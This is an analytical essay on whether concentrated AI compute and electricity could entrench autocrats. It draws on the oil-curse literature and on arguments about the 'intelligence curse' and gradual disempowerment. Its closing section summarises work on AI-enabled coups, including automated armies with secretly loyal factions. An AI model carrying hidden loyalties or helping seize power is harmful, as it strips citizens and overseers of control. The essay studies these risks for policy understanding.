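# How concentration of compute and energy shapes whether AI can sustain authoritarian rule

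## Chips, electricity and authoritarian rule: the background

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal settings, or parameters, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question, write code or search camera footage for a face. Both need a lot of electricity and specialised chips, often thousands of them working together in a data centre. Very few firms make these chips. A handful of American companies own most of them, and most of the chips are in the United States.

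Does that concentration help autocrats stay in power? People have long asked much the same about oil, since a government with oil money can pay its soldiers and supporters without asking much of its citizens. Unlike oil, AI can do some of a regime's work directly, by watching people or censoring what they write. But most rulers have to buy their chips from somebody else, while oil exporters have their own oil. The answer therefore depends a good deal on which inputs are scarce and who holds them.

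### From lithography machines to the power supply

The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, the most advanced circuits need machines that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the hardware and money behind AI.)

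Most chip designers don't manufacture their own chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. US export controls, which require a government license to sell certain goods to foreign buyers, restricted the Chinese firm Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

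A processor is little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The memory industry once had more than 20 significant producers, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Repeated gluts since the 1990s bankrupted most of them. TSMC makes the processors and also joins them with the memory in a single package.

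Supply is much tighter at some of these steps than at others. Epoch AI found that four American designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (the part of the chip that does the computing). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that phones and personal computers use logic from the same production lines, so an AI company that wanted more processors could outbid a phone maker. By late 2025, however, there was almost no memory left to bid for. Supply will be slow to catch up, since CNAS estimates that a new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes more, and the surviving manufacturers are wary of overbuilding after seeing it hurt their competitors. TSMC is investing $165 billion in plants in Arizona, which will move some production to the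 United States but leave it under TSMC's control.

Finished chips go into data centres, which Epoch AI (2025) estimates cost roughly $29 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Most of that money pays for the chips and servers. The biggest buyers are five technology companies known as hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power through their cloud businesses. Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips for its own products and AI models.

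The last input, electricity, differs from the others because every country produces some and no firm comes close to controlling the supply. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, about the peak demand of the state of New York. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, 30 gigawatts equals about 5% of average load in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom.

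Some autocracies have an advantage in electricity supply. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and that officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The value of this advantage depends on what is in short supply. Power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, CNAS reports, and in 2026 the tightest constraint shifted to chips. It may well shift back to power.

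### Where the chips are, who owns them and who makes them

In public debate, people often treat figures on where chips are located, who owns them and who makes them as interchangeable. These figures give quite different pictures of who could deny compute to whom.

The newest figures on where AI compute is located come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and findings that includes a database of chip imports, last updated on 12 November 2026. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), counted large computing clusters instead of chip shipments and found about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give nearly the same shares,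 with less than 5% for the European Union, but they also rely on Epoch AI's cluster data, so their figures are not an independent check.

Both methods put roughly three-quarters of the world's compute in the United States. China's share is much less certain, so the difference between 10% and 15% can't support strong conclusions. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that counts AI chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100) by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median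 is about a third of all China's compute.

Ownership is even more concentrated by firm than by country. The five hyperscalers, all American, held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or some five million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip sellers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These estimates come from company accounts and analysts' reports, and H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated speed, which users do not always get.

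In its ownership data, Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, hardly appear as owners because they rent the vast majority of the chips they use. A hyperscaler's chips may be in any country where it has built a data centre. The category "China" covers companies based in China, not the Chinese state. Even the "sovereign AI" projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, seem to belong mostly to companies. A ruler who wants to use the compute on his territory will usually have to get it from an owner, by contract, law or pressure, and outside the United States and China that owner is often foreign.

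Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing, and the United States depends on it, though American firms design most of the chips. China's position is weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had nonetheless overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power within China, at least by rated speed. Huawei could lead there despite its small output because official Nvidia exports to China had paused.

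These are all shares of a fast-growing total. The computing power of the AI chips sellers deliver each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country whose share stays at 1% will still have several times as much compute in two years. For a secret police force, the amount of compute may matter more than the country's share.

### The ruler's two problems

Political scientists tend to define authoritarian rule as a lack of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, defines an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete freely, elected officials who hold real power, and reasonable freedom for speech, media and civil society. It classes countries that fall too far short of this as autocracies.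 At the end of 2025 it counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. The category is broad and includes India and Indonesia as well as China. The survey also records a steep decline in democracy in the United States, which no longer ranks as a liberal democracy, although its elections have so far held up. Since most compute is in the United States, the question of whether AI can sustain authoritarian rule concerns current democracies as well as existing autocracies.

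The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes two problems an autocrat faces in staying in power. The first is control, because the population he has shut out of power may rise against him. The second is power-sharing. Hardly any ruler has enough resources to govern alone, so he depends on the support of a ruling coalition of officers, officials, party figures and business allies, who may turn on him.

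Authoritarian leaders have been in more danger from their own ruling coalitions than from mass protest. Svolik studied every authoritarian leader who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases where it was clear how the leader fell, regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

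But these data record the falls of leaders, and a regime can outlive its leader. Soviet rule went on as before when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The data also end before the Arab uprisings of 2011. They are good evidence that a technology which only helped a ruler watch the streets would not protect him from his more dangerous rivals, but weaker evidence about how whole regimes end.

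Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, sorts the tools rulers use for both problems into repression, co-optation (buying support with money, posts or privileges) and legitimation (gaining support or at least acceptance). In his account, these tools counter threats from ordinary citizens, organised opposition and splits in the elite. Svolik describes an example from Syria in 2011. As uprisings spread across the region, Bashar al-Asad's government froze electricity prices, increased heating-oil subsidies and raised public salaries. Within weeks of the first mass protests, it was arresting activists and firing on demonstrators.

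Co-optation takes money. Legitimation, Gerschewski argues, rests more on performance than people often assume, so a regime that promised prosperity has to deliver some. Repression is dangerous to the ruler in a less obvious way, because the weapons and organisation that let soldiers crush an opposition also let them move against him. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and short of equipment for that reason. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania fell within days in 1989, once his army refused to go on using force against the crowds. If machines could take over part of what soldiers, police and officials do, a ruler would have fewer people to fear and to pay, though how much machines could take over is disputed.

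### Rent, and four views of compute

The comparison with oil depends on the economic concept of rent. Rent is income above what it takes to keep an asset in production, and the asset's owner usually earns it by controlling something scarce. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for $70, the other $55 is rent. A state that relies largely on rent from abroad is called a rentier state, and much of the research on oil and autocracy concerns such states.

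Compute can also yield economic rent while chips are scarce. CNAS cites market data showing that renting an H100 by the hour cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though newer and better chips would normally have pushed the price down. The extra income could go to the chip designer, TSMC, the cloud company or the government that taxes the data centre, but only the government's share would go directly to a ruler.

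The idea that control of one vital input makes a ruler unassailable is old. The historian Karl Wittfogel thought the despotisms of Asia had rested on control of water for irrigation. Gerschewski mentions this theory but sets it aside, arguing that rulers and ruled now depend on each other in many more ways. This is more an assertion than a finding, and some writers on AI think the technology could remove those dependencies.

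On the entrenchment view, concentrated compute will make rulers independent of their people and so harder to remove. On the diffusion view, AI capability and its inputs spread too quickly for anyone to base lasting rule on controlling them. Supporters of the supplier-leverage view accept that compute is concentrated, but they point out that autocracies depend on foreign chips and conclude that concentration restrains these regimes more than it helps them. On the regime-politics view, hardware matters less than loyalty, information and bargaining within the elite, which decide whether a regime survives.

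## What research on oil found about the survival of autocracies

Political scientists have studied oil's role in sustaining autocracies more closely than that of any other resource, and much of their theory comes from specialists on the Middle East. Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rents, the money goes straight to the state, and only a few people help to generate it while the majority share it out or spend it.

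The money doesn't have to come from oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, mentions the fees Egypt collects from ships in the Suez Canal and the foreign aid Jordan receives. The money that Egyptians working abroad send home doesn't meet Beblawi's definition, because it goes to their families. Most farm exports don't meet it either, because they earn little rent, the income goes to private growers, and the work requires many workers.

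### How oil money might keep a ruler in power

Ross drew three explanations from case studies and theories of development. One, which he calls the rentier effect, works through the government's budget, and he divides it into taxation, spending and group-formation effects. A government with plenty of oil revenue can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may care less about how the government spends its money. This argument goes back to early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more taxes met demands for representation. Oil revenue also lets a government spend more on patronage for people who might otherwise press for change, and keep independent groups from forming, such as a business class that doesn't depend on the state.

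Specialists on the region disagreed about parts of this. John Waterbury saw little evidence for the taxation effect in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had produced revolts but no pressure for democracy. On group formation, Kiren Chaudhry argued that governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions, while Ruth First thought Libya had no consistent policy against a local business class and that the state's own ventures left that class little room.

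The repression effect is more direct. People in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else, but oil pays for the forces that stop them. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979, and the Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a presidential guard. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that such governments might also use force more freely because they depend less on taxes. Indiscriminate violence against taxpayers reduces tax revenue, but that loss matters less the more a government earns from oil and gas.

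Ross's modernization effect concerns society more than the state. As economies grow, more people usually go to school and work in factories and offices. According to modernization theory, educated people with specialised skills organise more easily and have more bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without these changes because the industry employs so few people.

### Ross's test

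Ross had data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, or 2,183 country-years (a country-year is one country observed in one year). He estimated this equation:

Regime(i,t) = a + b1·Oil(i,t−5) + b2·Minerals(i,t−5) + b3·log Income(i,t−5) + b4·Islam(i) + b5·OECD(i) + b6·Regime(i,t−5) + year effects

Here i is a country and t is a year. Regime is a democracy score from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Oil and Minerals are the values of fuel exports and other mineral exports, each as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP). Income is GDP per person. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD indicates whether a country is an older member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich industrial countries. Because the equation includes each country's score from five years earlier, it largely measures change over those five years. The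 year effects account for events that affected every country at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

The estimate for b1 was −0.0346. Other things equal, each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports went with a democracy score 0.0346 points lower five years later. Nigeria's fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, so its predicted loss is 45 × 0.0346, or nearly 1.6 points out of 10. (Ross gives 1.5.)

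But an oil discovery also makes a country richer, and richer countries in these data tended to be more democratic. Ross calculated the net effect for a hypothetical country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 points if its initial income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if its initial income is $8,000. The smaller drop fits the experience of rich countries such as Norway and Britain, where oil did no visible harm to democracy.

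Other minerals had about the same effect as oil, while food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, as expected from Beblawi's definition. The oil result held but weakened when Ross controlled for differences between regions. Adding a separate term for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula cut the oil coefficient by about 60%.

Ross's tests of the mechanisms were less conclusive. If oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low, adding taxes to the equation should shrink the oil coefficient, because taxes would account for part of oil's effect. The coefficient shrank by 17%. In separate tests, adding government consumption shrank it by 7% and adding military spending by 6%. The size of government, Ross's indirect measure of group formation, was associated with less democracy, but adding it left the oil coefficient unchanged. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but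 did not have noticeably larger ones. As for modernization, countries with a larger share of workers in industry were more democratic, but Ross found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs, and education and urbanization made no detectable difference.

These channels account for a fairly small part of the statistical link between oil and autocracy. The measures may have been too crude to capture the mechanisms, or something else about oil exporters may have made them autocratic. Ross called the results suggestive.

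### The dispute over the long run

In a footnote, Ross reported that the oil result disappeared when he added country fixed effects. Fixed effects give each country its own baseline, which accounts for everything about the country that stays the same throughout the period, such as its geography or colonial history. The regression then compares each country only with itself, for example by testing whether Nigeria was less democratic than usual in the years after it had exported more oil than usual.

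Without fixed effects, Saudi Arabia's low democracy score counts as evidence that oil hinders democracy, even if the kingdom would have been an absolute monarchy anyway. But fixed effects reveal little when the thing under study hardly changes. Saudi Arabia had both oil and an autocratic government in every year of Ross's data, so comparing the country with itself over time says little about what oil did there. The footnote therefore doesn't refute Ross's finding, but it does mean that his evidence came mostly from differences between countries, which can have many causes.

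For *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) collected data reaching back to 1800 so that they could observe many countries before oil or minerals became important to them. They worried that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Causation might also run backwards, because a badly governed country may develop little industry, leaving oil as a large share of a small economy.

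Haber and Menaldo's 2007 draft illustrates their reasoning by comparing Venezuela with neighbouring Colombia. The two had belonged to a single country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian in 1917, when Venezuela discovered oil. Oil mattered much less in Colombia, where net petroleum exports averaged under 2% of GDP from 1977 to 2003. If Colombia then followed much the same political path with far less oil, it is hard to attribute Venezuela's path to oil.

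In the published article, Haber and Menaldo concluded that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and many of their results suggested a "resource blessing". *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) re-examined the evidence. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries that Haber and Menaldo graphed, only eight showed the pattern predicted by the political resource curse, the hypothesis that resource income makes autocracies less likely to become democracies. Nineteen showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a fixed-effects model of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

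Andersen and Ross objected that a country's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened to it without oil. Most oil producers became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster. Comparing each producer only with its own past misses that difference, though Haber and Menaldo also ran some tests that compared oil producers with their neighbours.

The long period also contains less information than it seems to. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918. Only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. When Andersen and Ross split the data by period, using that $100 threshold, the pattern changed:

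| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, countries without significant oil | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Before 1980, oil made no noticeable difference to whether autocracies democratised. Afterwards, autocracies without oil democratised at more than twice the rate of oil producers. If those yearly rates held throughout the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, an autocracy without oil had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy over that period, and an oil producer had a 29% chance. The gap was wider still for countries producing over $500 of oil per person, which had only a 0.74% chance of democratising each year.

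### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross attribute the break to a change in who received the rent. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, took most of the rents from oil outside the West. They owned or controlled the local firms that pumped the oil and ran most of the world's oil shipping and marketing, so they could sell oil within their own companies at prices that kept profits out of host governments' reach.

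Demand then began to outrun new discoveries, and exporting countries started acting together through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Governments rewrote contracts in their own favour or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

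Andersen and Ross tested for the break by taking Haber and Menaldo's fixed-effects models and letting oil have one effect before a chosen year and another after it. For every break they tried from 1982 to 1990, more oil income led to less democracy in the later period, and the result was statistically significant. The effect was modest: on a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by one point over five years with the break set at 1980, and by 4.7 points with the break at 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because the models combine autocracies with democracies and other studies suggest that oil mainly affects autocracies.

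The data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it explains oil's apparent effect on the survival of autocracies. Nationalisation gave governments a larger share of oil revenue, but oil prices also leapt in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so the timing alone can't show whether the larger share or the higher revenue mattered more. Oil producers fell behind because many other autocracies democratised in the 1980s and 1990s, not because producers as a group became less democratic. Oil seems to have helped rulers withstand that wave of democratisation, so its effect might be harder to see when few autocracies are under such pressure.

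Gaps in the data may explain some of the disagreement. Ross could use only 2,183 of 3,752 possible country-years, because the rest lacked a figure for at least one variable. Nearly everyone in the field drops incomplete observations, but autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, so the remaining observations are not a fair sample. *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017) instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and combines the results.

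Ross's 2001 finding did not hold up in Lall's reanalysis, but the finding of a resource curse after the 1970s did. Lall reanalysed seven studies in all, and the new results consistently showed that oil had antidemocratic effects only after governments took over the industry. Because he reused other researchers' data, his work is not an independent confirmation, but it removes one serious reason for doubt. He also found that oil and similar revenues have prolonged dictatorships and destabilised democracies since 1980. The evidence on democracies conflicts, however, since the research Andersen and Ross cite finds no average effect on them.

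### Why rulers take over the oil, and when oil helps democracy

In *Power Grab* (2020), which Slaski (2021) reviews in *Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources*, Paasha Mahdavi considers why rulers don't all nationalise at once if nationalisation helps them so much. A state takeover can make an industry less efficient, so a ruler gives up some future income in return for control of the money now. Mahdavi argues that this trade is most attractive to insecure leaders. If he is right, simply comparing rulers who nationalised with those who did not would understate how much nationalisation helps, because the nationalisers were in more danger to begin with.

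Slaski accepts the argument but wonders how far it extends beyond oil. Any industry that yields large, easily collected profits might tempt a ruler, and he names gemstones, timber and some kinds of capital-intensive foreign investment, a description that could include data centres. He also doubts that rulers today could repeat the seizures of the 1970s, which often came with little compensation, because sanctions and stronger investment law might deter them. When Hugo Chávez tightened his control over Venezuela's state oil company, the United States strongly resisted, though China and Cuba supported him.

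Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who studied the successor states of the Soviet Union, argue that oil does political harm only where the government dominates the industry. The long-run figures fit this argument fairly well. Between 1940 and 1980, when the large Western oil companies known as the Seven Sisters took most of the rents, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. But the figures give little support to their earlier, stronger claim that privately owned oil helps democracy, since oil producers did not become democracies noticeably more often.

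Thad Dunning found that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries. The rich there have reason to fear democracy, because a poor majority might vote to tax their fortunes. If the state has large resource rents, the majority can pay for its programmes out of those instead, so economic elites are less likely to resist democratisation, as Haber and Menaldo summarise his conclusion. Oil money can therefore help a ruler buy off the public, but it can also make his wealthy supporters less afraid of losing him. Which effect is stronger depends on the country, and this may partly explain why the average effects found worldwide are small.

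### When the money runs out

One test of the theory is what happens when oil income falls. In a 2004 study of developing countries between 1960 and 1999, the political scientist Benjamin Smith found that oil wealth was associated with longer-lasting regimes, even after he accounted for repression. The price collapse of the 1980s brought more protest to the most oil-dependent states but did not make their regimes noticeably more likely to fall. He suggested that researchers look for the explanation in the coalitions these rulers had built.

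A bust may also do little damage because the public doesn't feel all of it. Andersen and Ross point out that most oil-rich countries keep savings funds for lean years and tend to borrow heavily when prices drop. Governments can therefore keep paying their supporters' salaries and subsidies for some time after oil income falls.

A permanent decline in oil production is harder for an autocracy to wait out than a temporary one. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. Because the exact year of a country's peak is hard to predict, they treated the timing as close to random and compared democracy scores before and after the peak, with country and year fixed effects.

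Before the peak, these countries' scores followed the group average. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points above that trend on a scale of 0 to 100. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 points for the larger producers among them. But there were only six of those larger producers, and the difference between them and the smaller ones was not statistically significant. With the general trend removed, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic ten years after the peak than at the peak.

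The change in government revenue also fit the theory. Revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive.

The main qualification is that the gains are relative to other oil producers. Countries that peaked after 1980 had been becoming less democratic relative to countries without oil until the peak. That decline then levelled off, but they remained much less democratic than countries without oil. The sample also includes established democracies such as Denmark and the United Kingdom, although leaving out the most and least democratic countries barely changed the estimates. In 13 countries, the peak came close to a political or economic shock that might have affected democracy, such as the 1969 coup in Libya, but the main result held when these countries were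 excluded.

Repression did not closely track oil revenue. In the 2022 study, killings and torture by government agents stayed at about the same level for a decade after the peak and only then fell sharply. *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* reports that governments expecting new oil wealth step up repression after a discovery but before they can use the oil. The proposed explanation is that rebels see an opportunity in those years and the government wants to deny it to them. This repression can't depend on oil revenue, because the revenue has not arrived. Ross's repression effect, in which oil pays for police who prevent democracy, therefore explains only part of what happens.

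### What counts as survival

Most of these researchers measured how democratic a country was, or whether it became a democracy, not how long a ruler lasted. When one autocrat overthrows another, a country's democracy score may hardly change. Muammar Qaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969, when the country's oil production per person was close to its peak, and a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979 despite his heavy military spending. Both countries remained autocracies, so both can count as cases in which oil and authoritarian rule went together. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the fallen leaders in Svolik's data, so a study of democratisation can overlook the danger that many autocrats have most reason to fear. Smith and some of the researchers whose work Lall reanalysed did study regime survival directly, and their results also suggest that oil helps, but a regime can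 survive by replacing its leader.

The research on oil suggests that a resource, whether oil or compute, is most likely to prop up an autocracy under these conditions:

- The resource earns a large rent compared with the size of the country's population and economy. The gap in democratisation was widest for the biggest oil producers per person.
- The government collects most of the rent. This condition has the best support, because oil had no visible effect on democratisation while foreign companies kept the profits. A company's earnings help a ruler in this way only if he can tax them, seize them or direct how the company spends them.
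- The money comes from abroad and few citizens work to produce it, so the ruler can collect it without taxing or bargaining with most of the population. The contrast between oil and food exports supports this, but Ross's direct tests of the mechanism were weak.
- The ruler can keep the resource productive, and go on selling what it yields, after he takes control. Oil producers managed this once they no longer needed the Seven Sisters on the companies' terms. The evidence here is historical, and none of these statistical studies isolates the condition.
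- The income lasts for decades, or the government can save and borrow enough to cover the bad years. Oil regimes got through temporary busts much better than permanent declines in production.
- The ruler uses the money to hold on to the people who could remove him, above all the army and his ruling coalition. Libya's king and Iran's shah both had oil money and fell anyway.
- The country is already an autocracy. The evidence that resource income undermines established democracies is mixed, and in very unequal countries it may even make the rich more willing to accept democracy.

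## The case that concentrated compute will entrench rulers

People who think AI will entrench rulers make two arguments. The first is that a government that lives on income from AI has less reason to look after its people. The second is that AI could do the work of the soldiers, police and officials who can bring a ruler down today by refusing to obey. Oil money can pay soldiers without making them loyal, but AI could make a ruler less dependent on their loyalty. Concentrated compute matters more to the second argument.

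### A government that earns little from its people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from the premise that states and large companies have reason to treat ordinary people well, because people bring in money as taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes work collects more when its citizens are healthy and well educated, so it builds schools, roads and courts, and often ends up granting some freedoms as well.

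If AI comes to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, governments will collect most of their revenue from companies that produce or use AI, and spending on people will earn them very little. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil brought in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest that it would be a warning sign if other countries' budgets started to look like those of the oil states.

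Concentration matters in this argument because it makes AI income easier to tax. Drago and Laine compare AI to coal and oil, which also require huge investments and tend to end up controlled by a few. A tax office can collect from a handful of very profitable companies much more easily than from millions of workers, and it needs much less public cooperation to do so.

Those who warn of an intelligence curse expect it to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil fields run dry, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and workers have to pump the oil and get it to port. AI won't run out, and with good enough robots it could take over the remaining jobs, including those in the army and the civil service.

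But oil states don't all neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, repeats the comparison with oil states but overstates it, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

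So we can't predict how a ruler will treat his people from his revenue alone. Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt have won concessions in the past, but they doubt that this will last. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger has passed. A state with advanced AI could also spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising. Their argument about revenue therefore depends on the argument that AI will help rulers suppress revolts.

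### An example with schools

In an invented example, a ruler spends 10 on schooling, which raises the country's output by 40. He taxes output at 30%, so he gets 12 back, makes a profit of 2, and keeps the schools open. Then AI takes over much of the work the pupils would have done, and the same schooling raises output by only 20. He now gets back 6, loses 4, and stops funding the schools. This helps his treasury but leaves the country worse off, because it gives up 20 in output to save 10.

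The ruler pays for schooling only if the tax on the extra output is more than the cost. At a tax rate of 30%, schooling that costs 10 has to raise output by more than 33.

The ruler's income from AI isn't part of this calculation. If schooling still returned 12, even a very rich ruler would gain by paying for it. The incentive disappears because people's work has become less valuable, and a government could earn a great deal from AI long before that happened. A large AI income does make it easier for him to give up the profit of 2, which he might want to do if he fears educated citizens will organise against him.

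The threat of unrest can lead a ruler to fund schools even when the taxes they bring in don't cover their cost. Suppose closing the schools would cause unrest that costs him 5. Keeping them open is then worth 11 to him, 6 in taxes and 5 in unrest avoided. That is more than the schools cost, so he keeps paying for them. If AI surveillance cuts the cost of unrest to 1, the schools are worth only 7, which is less than they cost, and he closes them.

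### States that could do without citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond money in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think states serve their people partly because people vote and partly because no state has ever been able to function without them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and police, and write, interpret and enforce the law, which gives them some influence even without free elections. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why both became democracies about two generations later.

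AI could weaken each of these links. Tax revenue would come from AI profits. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support, but machines would have no family ties to that population. Judges and officials use their own judgment when they apply a rule. If AI systems both drafted and applied the laws, the law might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI help.

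Nobody has to plan this. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states and to save money. AI would also appeal to them because, provided that people can control them, AI systems don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Kulveit and colleagues state that condition explicitly. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the income would give it leverage over the people it paid, because they would depend on the state while it no longer depended on their work or taxes. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies heavily enough to support everyone might fall behind countries that didn't. In reply, *Position* proposes passing the tax early, before governments lose their reason to care.

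The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on very capable AI but not on concentrated compute. If thousands of firms owned the chips, AI could still displace workers and the state could still tax the profits. The argument also fits poorly with the claim that rulers will entrench themselves, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which citizens and even politicians gradually lose control over decisions. A ruler might keep his title while AI systems wrote his laws and gave him advice he was in no position to question.

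### The people who can say no

Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, makes the argument in terms of force in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper uses "coup" to cover both military and executive coups. In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power until nothing is left of the old legal order, as happened in Venezuela.

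Taking power may require few people. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's research on military coups. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, most soldiers side with them and the coup succeeds.

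Keeping power takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule and it couldn't run the country without their cooperation. He argues that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. The ruler also wouldn't need to control the whole of an automated army. It could be enough for 10% of it to be secretly loyal to him if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

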